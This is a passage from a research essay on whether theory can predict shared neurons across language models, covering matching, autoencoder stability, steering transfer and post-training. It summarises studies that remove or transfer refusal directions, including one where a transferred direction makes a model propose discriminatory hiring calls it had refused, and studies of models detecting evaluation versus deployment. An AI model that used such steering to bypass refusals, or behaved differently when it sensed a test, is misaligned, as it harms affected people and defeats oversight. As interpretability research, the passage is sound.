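The compute needed for matching should rise faster for larger models, since the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of neurons. From the smallest pair to the largest, the number of correlations grew about 2,500-fold and the compute only 48-fold, so the small runs were probably mostly overhead. If compute grew with the square of the number of neurons beyond that point, matching two models with ten times as many neurons as the largest pair would take about 19,000 GPU-hours. A company that trains such models could easily spare that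 much. Saving compute on matching is therefore a poor reason to want a theory.

Researchers who already have a precise label for a neuron don't need the first model to look for a similar neuron in a new one. To find a neuron for "the previous token contains a comma", they can mark the tokens that follow a comma in some text and correlate the marks with every neuron in the new model. For a model with 2 million neurons, this takes 2 million correlations, whereas matching it with another model of that size takes 4 trillion. Matching is more useful for finding neurons that nobody has thought to look for.

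All these methods require activations, however. A developer can match its own models, and anyone can match models with published weights. Researchers who can only send text to a model and read its replies can't use these methods on that model, so an expectation derived from theory would be most valuable to them.

But they would also lack most of what a dynamical theory needs as input, because outsiders often don't know a commercial model's training data, exact architecture or optimiser settings. A theory that needs those details to predict a model's neurons would be no help to them.

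They would need a more robust result, that $p(g)$, the probability that a training run produces a neuron for $g$, is close to one for every recipe within some broad class. Knowing which recipes fall outside that class would be as useful as knowing which fall inside it. A recipe with an extra constraint in the objective, as in DINOv3, or with a different optimiser, such as Muon, might fall outside. Matching can show that a pattern no longer holds in a particular pair of models, but predicting which changes will disrupt it requires either a theory or a great many training runs.

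### Another seed, another size or another family

Even between models that differ only in random seed, the easiest case, most findings about individual neurons don't carry over, because so few neurons are universal. The universal ones look dependable in GPT-2 medium, where each usually correlates about equally well with its matches in all four other models.

Four successes in four attempts are still weak evidence about $p(g)$. If $p(g)$ were 0.47, a neuron would have matches in all four models about 5 percent of the time, so four matches can't rule out values much below one. The evidence is even weaker because researchers used the same four comparisons to classify these neurons as universal. Training another fifty copies of a small model would settle the question for that model. A theory would add more for frontier models, since nobody is likely to train fifty copies of one for this purpose.

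The Rosetta counts are limited evidence about whether findings carry over between models of different sizes. Dravid and colleagues counted how many neurons two small models share and how many two large models share, but not how many of a small model's neurons have a counterpart in a large one.

The capacity-allocation model implies that nearly all the small model's shared neurons should also appear in the large one. If features have the same ranking in both models, the features that are well isolated in the small model are the highest-ranked of the larger set that are well isolated in the large one. In the earlier example with $\beta = 2$, about 50 features have their own neuron in a network of 10,000 neurons, and all of them are among the roughly 500 that do in a network of a million. Findings would then carry over to the large network very well, but they would cover only a tenth of its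 shared neurons. The shift towards code and mathematics in larger models is compatible with this, because neurons for ordinary prose can become a smaller fraction of the shared neurons without becoming fewer. Matching the smallest Pythia model directly with the larger ones would test the prediction.

Every Rosetta pair in the language-model study matches neurons from two different model families, which is good evidence that some neurons recur despite differences in data and architecture. Their layer is less predictable, because Dravid and colleagues found shared neurons at many depths. These were concentrated in the early layers of some models, but no single pattern held across model sizes. Someone who knows a neuron's relative depth in one model therefore can't assume its counterpart is at the same relative depth in another.

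### Features from sparse autoencoders

Most neurons are not shared between models, but the features behind them may transfer better. Nandan and colleagues cite Lan and others (2025), who found significant alignment between sparse-autoencoder features in different language models. However, a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network with its own random seed, which complicates the comparison.

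Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features depended on the seed in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders, a common type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, depended more on the seed than an older type that uses a penalty to keep features inactive. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down activations but shouldn't be mistaken for a complete list of what the model really uses.

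Disagreement between autoencoders trained on the same model complicates any comparison between models. If two autoencoders agree on only 30 percent of their features when they describe the same layer of the same model, a feature's lack of a counterpart in a different model may reflect the autoencoder's seed rather than any difference between the models. A study of transfer would need to measure how much two autoencoders disagree within one model, and how much more they disagree between models.

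The missing 70 percent seem to have a disproportionately small effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independently trained autoencoder. Features with a high probability carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the language model's predictions. Unstable features individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

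Gerasimov and colleagues also use an artificial example to show how a feature can be unstable without being noise. Suppose a model represents a feature in two dimensions, as a point in a plane. One autoencoder may describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical axis, and another with two diagonals. None of their axes match, but both autoencoders have found the same plane. The plane, or subspace, is stable, while the choice of axes is an accident of each autoencoder's training. A theory that predicted individual autoencoder features would therefore have to predict that accident.

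Neurons don't have this problem, because the model's architecture fixes the axes and no second training run is involved. This is a good reason to study shared neurons even though there are few of them. It also suggests that, for features without a neuron of their own, a theory of training might do better to predict subspaces than single directions.

### Steering directions mapped between models

The most direct evidence that interventions transfer comes from steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. They often compute this vector by averaging the hidden states for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Models of different sizes have hidden states of different lengths, so a vector from one must be translated before it can be added to another.

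Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, learned such a translation from Gemma-2-2B to the larger Gemma-2-9B. They ran the same text through both models and looked for the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and constant $\mathbf{p}$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big\|\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_S(x)+\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{h}_T(x)\big\|,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_S$ and $\mathbf{h}_T$ are hidden states of the small and the large model. For base models, they used 10 million tokens from The Pile. They then extracted a steering vector in the small model, translated it and added it to the large one.

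In one test, they contrasted 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones to obtain a vector that affects whether the model refuses. The translated vector had the same effect on Gemma-2-9B as one extracted directly from that model. Steering with translated and native vectors also gave highly correlated results on most of a set of multiple-choice tasks about the model's own behaviour. The refusal test used only 15 responses for each steering strength, and the team first searched for layers at which steering worked in both models, so it shows that a translation exists under favourable conditions.

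Their explanation is that all models trained on similar data draw on one universal set of features. The evidence they offer for this is much weaker than the steering results. They took the feature vectors of two sparse autoencoders, one for each Gemma model, and fitted the linear map that best turns the large model's 16,384 vectors into the small model's. The remaining error was about 114, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences, and they call this low. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual for such autoencoders, the small model's vectors have a total size of $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. The large model's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so even with completely unrelated vectors the fit would leave an error of about

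$$128\sqrt{1-\frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}}\approx 113.$$

The fit would then be no better than chance. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices, but that may only be because those matrices had larger entries. We should also expect a poor fit, since the procedure pairs features by their position in each list, and nothing makes two separately trained autoencoders list their features in the same order.

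Other teams have found similar transfer between model sizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion, and between GPT-2 models. The transferred vectors mostly worked much like the originals, provided the two models' output vocabularies had a similar geometry. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) moved directions associated with harmful tool use from smaller to larger models in the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families, and report success in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, Ministral-3-14B refuses to exclude job applicants who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. When the team adds a direction from the 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral-3-14B proposes a call to the hiring software that applies those criteria.

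All three used models from the same family. Bello and colleagues name differences in tokenisation as a major obstacle to working across families. Comparisons can avoid this problem by averaging activations over shared stretches of text, as in the Rosetta test. Interventions are harder because they must act on the tokens that the receiving model processes.

Learning the translation also requires hidden states from the receiving model, and anyone who has those can usually extract a steering vector there directly. Bonás and colleagues give a good reason to translate anyway, which is that a well-behaved model may produce too few harmful tool calls to estimate a direction from, while a smaller or less well-aligned relative produces plenty. They fit the translation on harmless inputs only, but still have to choose the layer and steering strength in the receiving model. For Llama, they chose layer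 26 of 32 in the small model and layer 78 of 80 in the large one, so relative depth would have been a poor guide to the choice.

Steering vectors could transfer perfectly between two models that have no neurons in common, because a linear map can undo any rotation. Derivations that ignore individual coordinates are therefore more relevant to this kind of transfer than they are to neurons. In Karkada and colleagues' theory of word2vec-like models, a model with 100 dimensions and one with 200, trained on the same text, share their 100 strongest features up to a rotation. A linear map can then carry any direction in the small model to the large one. But a contrast that depends on the large model's other 100 features doesn't exist in the small model.

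Bello and colleagues ask for this kind of condition. They don't know how large the difference in size can be before the transfer breaks down, and they hope for a formal account that would let researchers check some conditions and then transfer safely. For word2vec-like models, the condition is that the contrast lies within the features the small model has learned, but nobody has derived a condition for transformers.

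### The same model after post-training

Unlike the language models in the Rosetta counts, the assistants people use have been through post-training, which starts from the finished pretrained weights. Neuron 512 before post-training is still neuron 512 afterwards, so researchers can compare the two directly. They need to know how much the neuron has changed.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. The individual neurons they studied were entropy neurons, which are last-layer neurons that adjust the model's confidence, like the one in GPT-2. They cite Gurnee and colleagues (2024) and Stolfo and others (2024) as evidence that this mechanism recurs across models. To find entropy neurons, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then chose the ten whose weights least favour particular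 tokens. In five comparisons across Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, eight to ten of the ten neurons were the same before and after post-training. Two random sets of ten from the same quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's last layer would share 0.03 neurons on average.

Entropy neurons clearly persist through post-training, at least in their output weights. Du and colleagues also conclude that these neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. That doesn't quite follow, because a neuron with unchanged output weights can still become more or less active if the layers before it change, and the comparison didn't include activations.

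Some directions in the hidden state survive post-training better than others, and a direction that separates true from false statements survives well. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier built from the base model's direction was about as accurate on the post-trained model as one built from the post-trained model's own direction. Their accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction also switched the post-trained model's answers between true and false about as effectively as adding its own.

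The direction for refusing requests mostly does not survive. Du and colleagues removed it from the hidden state on harmful requests, which should stop refusals, and added it on harmless ones, which should cause them. They counted responses that began with a phrase such as "I can't":

| Post-trained model | Harmful requests refused: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
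|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's direction is nearly useless for Llama and Gemma. Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too, but removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals from 85 to 13 percent, most of the effect of removing the model's own direction. The base direction also had a large effect on a version of Llama that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), where adding it made the model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests.

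The plausible explanation is that pretraining already teaches a model to distinguish truth from falsehood, whereas refusal comes largely from post-training. If so, findings about a base model carry over best when they concern something post-training had little reason to change. A theory of pretraining alone would have the same limitation.

Evidence on larger groups of neurons also points to partial change. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) measures how far models use the same neurons, comparing an instruction-tuned model with versions fine-tuned separately to translate between different pairs of languages. Fine-tuning reduced similarity to the original model moderately but systematically, and the fine-tuned versions remained much more similar to each other than to the original. Separate fine-tuning runs therefore seem to change neuron use in partly the same way, though all these runs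 taught translation. Reinforcement learning may also redistribute neurons across layers. *PolyFact* (2026) shows this for neurons specific to Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, but only in one set-up.

None of these comparisons tests whether a shared neuron keeps its causal role. An experiment could borrow the design of *CRANE* (2026), which identifies neurons needed for English, Chinese or Vietnamese in the base version of LLaMA2-7B and then tests the same sets in the chat version. As a control, it disables the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same parts of the network. Using this design on Rosetta neurons would show whether they keep their causal role after post-training, and whether they keep it more often than other neurons do.

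Two deployed models from different companies differ in several of these ways at once. Suppose two matching neurons in the base models correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.95 with its own post-trained version. If these differences are unrelated, the two post-trained neurons correlate at $0.95\times0.8\times0.95\approx0.72$. In the worst case, they correlate at only 0.29. Researchers who can inspect the internals of both deployed models should therefore match their neurons directly.

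### Could the theory include post-training?

A dynamical theory could in principle extend beyond pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss and the same update rule, so the equations are the same and only the data and starting weights change. But fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model instead of a simple random distribution of weights, so deriving a post-trained model from scratch would require deriving the pretrained one first.

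With access to the base model, there is a shortcut. One can take its weights $\theta_0$ as given and ask only how they change. If post-training moves them by a small amount $\Delta$, the activation of neuron $j$ becomes approximately

$$a_j(\mathbf{x};\theta_0+\Delta)\approx a_j(\mathbf{x};\theta_0)+\Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta a_j(\mathbf{x};\theta_0).$$

The gradient on the right can be computed from the base model. The approximation resembles the regime in which training hardly changes what neurons respond to, which describes pretraining poorly but might describe light fine-tuning fairly well. The theory would then have to predict $\Delta$ from the fine-tuning data, and predict when the approximation fails. The persistence of entropy neurons is encouraging for this approach, and the new refusal direction is a good test of it.

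Reinforcement learning is harder. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training changes the weights to increase the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of the model's own responses $y$, and $R$ is the reward. The training data now depend on the weights. If an early update makes some kind of response rare, the model gets few further chances to learn from it, so small differences between runs could grow. A theory would need a description of the reward as well as of the text, and developers often combine several such stages.

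The shortcut also loses part of a theory's appeal because it starts from measured weights, so it can't provide an expectation for a model that nobody has examined. A developer could still use it to predict which findings about a base model should survive the next round of fine-tuning, which would be useful because developers often post-train the same base model more than once.

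## Could it predict which units a future system will contain?

A developer planning a larger model might want to know five things about its shared neurons before training starts: how many there will be, how selective they will be on average, which domains they will cover, which particular features will get a neuron, and when in training each neuron will appear. The later questions generally take more information to answer. The growth curve already gives partial answers to the easier ones without any derivation.

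### What extrapolation already offers

Two models with 20 million neurons each would have ten times as many neurons as the largest models that Dravid and colleagues matched. If the growth exponent stays between 0.5 and 0.7, they should share three to five times as many neurons as the largest pair did. The forecast requires a count of shared neurons from smaller models in the same families, because the power law's constant factor differs between families. It also requires specifying both models, because a neuron can only be shared relative to another network.

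The capacity-allocation model doesn't remove the need for a count. For large networks, its prediction for the number of shared neurons works out as

$$R \approx \left(\frac{(\beta-1)\,\kappa N}{1+\tau}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Nobody has measured $\kappa$ or $\tau$ in a real network. Even in their simulations, Dravid and colleagues set the height of the theoretical curve so that it passed through the first data point. But the prediction depends on the two constants only through the ratio $\kappa/(1+\tau)$, so if $\beta$ were known, one count from a small pair of models would determine the prediction for every larger pair.

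Extrapolation predicts little more than the direction in which selectivity and domains will change. Shared neurons in larger models should be more selective on average, and more of them should respond to code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues sorted documents into five broad categories, so we can't use their trend to predict whether a model will have a neuron for database queries or for proofs by induction.

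| Prediction | What extrapolation gives | What a derivation would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shared neurons | Growth within the same families | The constant, and the effect of a new recipe |
| Average selectivity | An upward trend | The size of the change, and whether the typical neuron changes |
| Domains | More code and mathematics | The share of each domain, given the training data |
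| Particular features | Features that already have neurons in smaller models, probably | New features, with a probability for each |
| Time of appearance | Nothing yet for single neurons | A time for each feature, given the data and optimiser |

All of these extrapolations assume that the training recipe stays much the same. Besides DINOv3, *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) provides some evidence against relying on size and architecture alone. Robinson and Bonner used image models to predict a single person's brain responses to photographs, and measured how far the predictive information was concentrated in a few neurons. Vision transformers with the same architecture had more specialised neurons after self-supervised training, or after training to match images with text, than after training to classify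 images.

### Edge detectors and grid cells

Neuroscientists have been trying to derive the responses of single units from data and an objective for about thirty years. In 1996, Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ from which one could build small patches $I$ of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. They minimised

$$\sum_x \Big(I(x)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i),$$

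where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on using many patterns at once. The patterns that came out were short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to much the same patterns.

This is a success for the idea that the statistics of the data determine what single units do. But it explained cells that physiologists had described decades earlier, so it wasn't a forecast. It also explained only a kind of unit, not individual units, since another random start gives a different set of edges with the same general character. The equivalent for a language model would be to predict that many neurons will respond to single words, without saying which words.

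Grid cells are a more cautionary precedent. These neurons, found in rodents, fire whenever the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Several theories derive the lattice from how a limited number of neurons should represent position. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of this work, including the dispute over the theory that Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues developed for trained networks.

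In that theory, a simple linear readout of the network has to reproduce the activity of place cells, which respond near a single location. Each place cell has the profile of a narrow bump of width $\sigma_1$ minus a broader bump of width $\sigma_2$, a so-called difference of Gaussians. If both bumps have the same volume, the profile contains waves of frequency $k$ with strength

$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}.$$

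This is zero at $k=0$ and largest at $k^2 = 2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)/(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)$. A network with few neurons does best by representing waves close to that frequency, and if activity can't be negative, the waves combine into a hexagonal lattice. With $\sigma_2 = 2\sigma_1$, neighbouring lattice points should be about $7.5\,\sigma_1$ apart. If we remove the broad bump, the strongest frequency is zero and there is no lattice.

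Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that grid cells appear in such networks only under particular design choices. Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, which Schaeffer and colleagues answered twice. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for finely tuned parameters a fatal problem, because the brain could use those parameters. They are more concerned about the choice of place-cell profile, because real place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians, and many profiles that are more realistic produce no grid cells in this framework.

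One defence of the theory is that, in its equations, the profile causes the lattice, so the theory predicts which networks will have one. I think that defence works for the artificial networks, but it doesn't explain why a brain would have the required profile.

The theory also predicted the wrong orientations. Its lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, whereas neighbouring grid cells in a real brain share one orientation. The discrepancy disappears if the network must also track its position from its own movements. Dorrell and Whittington find that several distinct lattices, as in real animals, appear only when the objective combines this tracking with a nonlinear readout. So theorists who knew which cells they wanted to explain still had to revise the objective several times.

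Researchers who study language models have one advantage over neuroscientists who study grid cells, because a developer writes the training objective down. But in both fields, theorists have to supply the properties of the data that their predictions depend on. The lattice spacing of grid cells follows from the frequency spectrum of the place cells, and the number of shared neurons in the capacity-allocation model follows from the value of $\beta$.

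### A predictable family with unpredictable members

Even when the objective, the data and the algorithm are all known exactly, it may be impossible to predict what one training run will learn. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports this for small networks that learn group arithmetic. In the main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and must compute the result of applying one after the other.

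Each reordering can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. There are only a few basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations, and six of them are useful for this task. The simplest assigns each reordering +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues showed that their networks store such matrices in the input weights, multiply them in the MLP layer and compare the product with each possible answer.

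The main network used two of the six representations. It learned the one with +1 and −1 after about 250 passes through the data, and a four-dimensional one after about 50,000. The two accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the output that came from these two, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest was mostly noise.

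Which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order all varied with the random seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality holds in a weak form, in which all networks follow the same principles, but not in a strong form, in which they all contain the same parts. Six representations allow up to 63 combinations, far fewer than everything a network could conceivably do, but the theory can't predict which combination a given run will learn.

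Natural text might make prediction easier, because its features differ greatly in importance. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis of modular addition, unequal strengths determined the order of learning. But the advantage shrinks further down the ranking. With $\beta = 2$, neighbouring features differ in importance by about 2 percent at rank 100 and 0.2 percent at rank 1,000.

Random starting weights can easily outweigh differences that small. In the deep linear network with $\eta = 1$, a pattern of strength 1 that starts at 0.001 is half learned at $t \approx 3.45$. A pattern of strength 0.95 that starts at 0.002 is half learned earlier, at $t \approx 3.24$. A theory could therefore predict the most important features with confidence but would have to give probabilities for the rest.

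### The same recipe can succeed or fail by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the random seed affects what a model can do. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

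As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The proportion of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose mostly gradually, with a sharp change between two and three layers. Someone who trained one model at each size could have seen either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seed.

To use less compute than training language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the right format. With 10 percent, some runs still scored close to zero, while others scored 25 percent (the level of guessing)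 or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored at about the level of guessing or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that level consistently with 10 percent.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the test questions instead of accuracy, so they aren't just a product of strict marking. The training losses of the same runs formed a single smooth peak. A developer can therefore predict a model's overall loss very well and still not know whether it will have a particular skill.

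These experiments tested behaviour rather than neurons. All the Qwen runs also started from the same pretrained weights below the last attention layer, so models trained from scratch might vary more. Still, the results support predicting $p(g)$, the probability that a run produces a neuron for $g$. If $p(g)$ is 0.5, a theory that gives 0.5 is correct, even though a developer can't use it to determine whether the next run will produce that neuron.

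### When induction heads form

The best existing prediction about a specific component concerns timing. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens and varied the batch size $B$ (the number of text passages per training step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each passage). They also analysed existing Pythia models. The number of training tokens at which induction heads form is approximately

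$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

The predicted time is about 46 million tokens when each step uses 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million when each step uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Repeating six settings with two more seeds each gave similar times.

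The equation is an empirical fit, like the growth curve for shared neurons. Aoyama and colleagues expect that a different vocabulary size would change the timing. They also found that no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In experiments with artificial text, whether the heads formed depended mainly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. Both properties can be measured in the data before training, so they are the kind of input a dynamical theory would use.

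Induction heads are an unusually easy case, though, because researchers knew what they were looking for and because copying repeated sequences helps with almost any text. Predicting when a known unit will form can evidently be easier than predicting which units will form.

Timing many features at once convincingly is much harder. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the hidden states of the finished Pythia-12B as it processed exam questions. They labelled the features automatically and checked when the reliably labelled ones became active during training. Fewer than 3 percent were active in the first 1,000 steps and more than 99 percent at the end. In between, the share dropped by 32 percentage points over 10,000 steps and then rose by 56 over the next 10,000. Among finished models, the active share was under 5 percent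 at 160 million parameters and about 95 percent at 410 million.

Such jumps may reflect the method more than the models. The autoencoder describes the final 12-billion-parameter model, so if an earlier checkpoint represents a concept along a different direction, the method counts the concept as missing. Sawmya and colleagues rotated the smaller models' hidden states to align with the large model's, but a rotation can't correct every difference. Dravid and colleagues' counts in the Pythia family show no comparable jump between these two sizes.

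### Does evaluation awareness grow predictably?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It is a useful case because two studies disagree about how its internal signal changes with model size. The signal is a direction in the hidden state, not a neuron.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they used 203 examples contrasting tests with deployment to compute a direction, in the same way as a steering vector, and checked how well it separated the two kinds of prompt in a set of 400 others. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind, so 0.5 means chance. The best layer's distance from 0.5 increased with model size,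 and they describe this trend as a power law that makes forecasts possible.

One reason to doubt the forecast is that the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail. Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because their pattern was anomalous, citing reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. The signal did not grow with size in those models. They list only ten models for the four remaining families, so the total of 15 may include the excluded ones.

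In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used nearly the same method on 11 models, with more sizes per family. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. In the table, depth 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
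|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
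| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

With 400 prompts, the sampling error of each AUROC is roughly 0.025. The drop from the 3B to the 7B Qwen model is therefore about three standard errors, and the drop from the smallest to the largest Gemma model is more than four. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, though he couldn't rule out a general familiarity with texts about AI evaluation.

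The two studies agree on Qwen 2.5, the only family both examined, where neither found a steady rise. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, whereas Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The safest reading is that the trend depends on the family, so size alone can't support a forecast.

The depth column suggests that the probes may not detect the intended distinction. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 means the first one, and Manek read the hidden state before that layer's attention, when each token's hidden state depends only on the token itself. The best probe for this model therefore works from the words in the prompt, whatever their order. A difference in vocabulary is a simpler explanation for this model's result than Manek's suggestion that larger models might represent the distinction more abstractly. A trend in such a signal could partly be a trend in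 how models represent individual words.

### The feature spectrum is itself a forecast

A theory of shared neurons would take the ranking of features by importance as an input. Researchers can in principle measure that ranking as long as the training data stay the same. If a new capability comes from new data, someone has to predict that data before using the theory to predict the units.

In the earlier example with $\beta = 2$ and a million neurons, the top 500 features get their own neurons. If a developer quadruples the share of some kind of text, and the importance of its features quadruples too, one of those features at rank 800 moves up to about rank 400 and gets a neuron. With a theory, the developer could do this calculation as soon as they had chosen the data, which would be useful for comparing possible data mixtures. The theory couldn't be used to predict what developers will choose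 to train on in two years. A ranking based on today's data also leaves out any feature that never occurs in that data.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because a feature's importance then depends on how much it increases the reward. A feature that tracks whether the last command returned an error hardly helps predict ordinary web text, but it may be very useful when a model is learning to use software. A ranking measured on the pretraining text would place that feature far too low.

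The ranking also depends on what the model does during training. Suppose a rewarded trick occurs by chance once in a million attempts. Training with 100,000 attempts then has about a 10 percent chance of producing it. With a million attempts the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million it is almost certain. A feature that supports the trick becomes important only after the trick has occurred. When the trick is neither very unlikely nor almost certain to occur, two runs of the same recipe could produce different rankings, and even someone with full access to the data, the reward and the code could give only a probability for each ranking.

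If the capabilities we most need warning about arise in this way, the theory would be worst at predicting them. It could still make conditional forecasts, such as which units to expect if a developer adds a given dataset. The usefulness of those forecasts depends on how early the developer settles on a training recipe.

### How to test such a theory fairly

Every theory discussed here could have been adjusted to fit results that its authors already knew. A fair test would have researchers publish the predictions before training the models. Small language models would be enough for a first attempt, and the test could go as follows:

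1. Draw up a list of candidate features without looking at any neurons. The several hundred properties that Gurnee and colleagues used to label neurons in GPT-2 would be a reasonable start, together with topics and document types.
2. Estimate from the text alone how much each feature helps to predict the next token, for instance by adding it to a simple statistical model and measuring the drop in loss. This gives the ranking and a value for $\beta$.
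3. Count the shared neurons in one small pair of models to fix the remaining constant. Then register a number of shared neurons for each larger size, and for each feature a value of $p(g)$ and a time of appearance.
4. Train about 20 models at each size from different seeds, and match their neurons with a test that includes a minimum correlation and a rotated baseline, both set in advance.

With 20 seeds, the standard error of a measured $p(g)$ is at most 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a feature that nearly always gets a neuron from one that does so half the time. Researchers could score the list by averaging the squared difference between each registered probability and the outcome of each run, which penalises both wrong guesses and overconfidence.

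The importance estimates wouldn't have to be very precise. With $\beta = 2$, an error of a factor of two in a feature's importance changes its rank by a factor of about 1.4. If no error were larger than that, roughly the first 70 percent of the predicted list would be correct, and any mistakes would be concentrated near the cutoff.

The theory would also have to predict better than simple baselines. For the number of shared neurons, the obvious baseline is a power law fitted to smaller models. For the list of features, the baseline is to assume that the next model will have neurons for the same features as the previous one, plus the most frequent features that are still missing. A theory that only matched these baselines might still explain why shared neurons form, but it wouldn't improve forecasts.

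The capacity-allocation model might well predict the wrong counts, because the feature frequencies measured so far mostly imply faster growth than has been observed.

The most informative part of the test would be changing the training recipe. The researchers could double the share of code in the data or replace Adam with Muon, and register how they expect the count and list of units to change before training a second set of models. A theory based on the data and the optimiser must be able to predict these changes, which a curve fitted to the old recipe can't do.

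## What would it add to a safety audit?

An auditor wants to know whether a particular model has a problem, such as an objective its developer never intended. A theory of shared neurons would have to improve on the tools auditors already use to find such problems. Some of those tools examine the model's internals, but they work with directions and learned features and make almost no use of single neurons.

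### What auditors look at now

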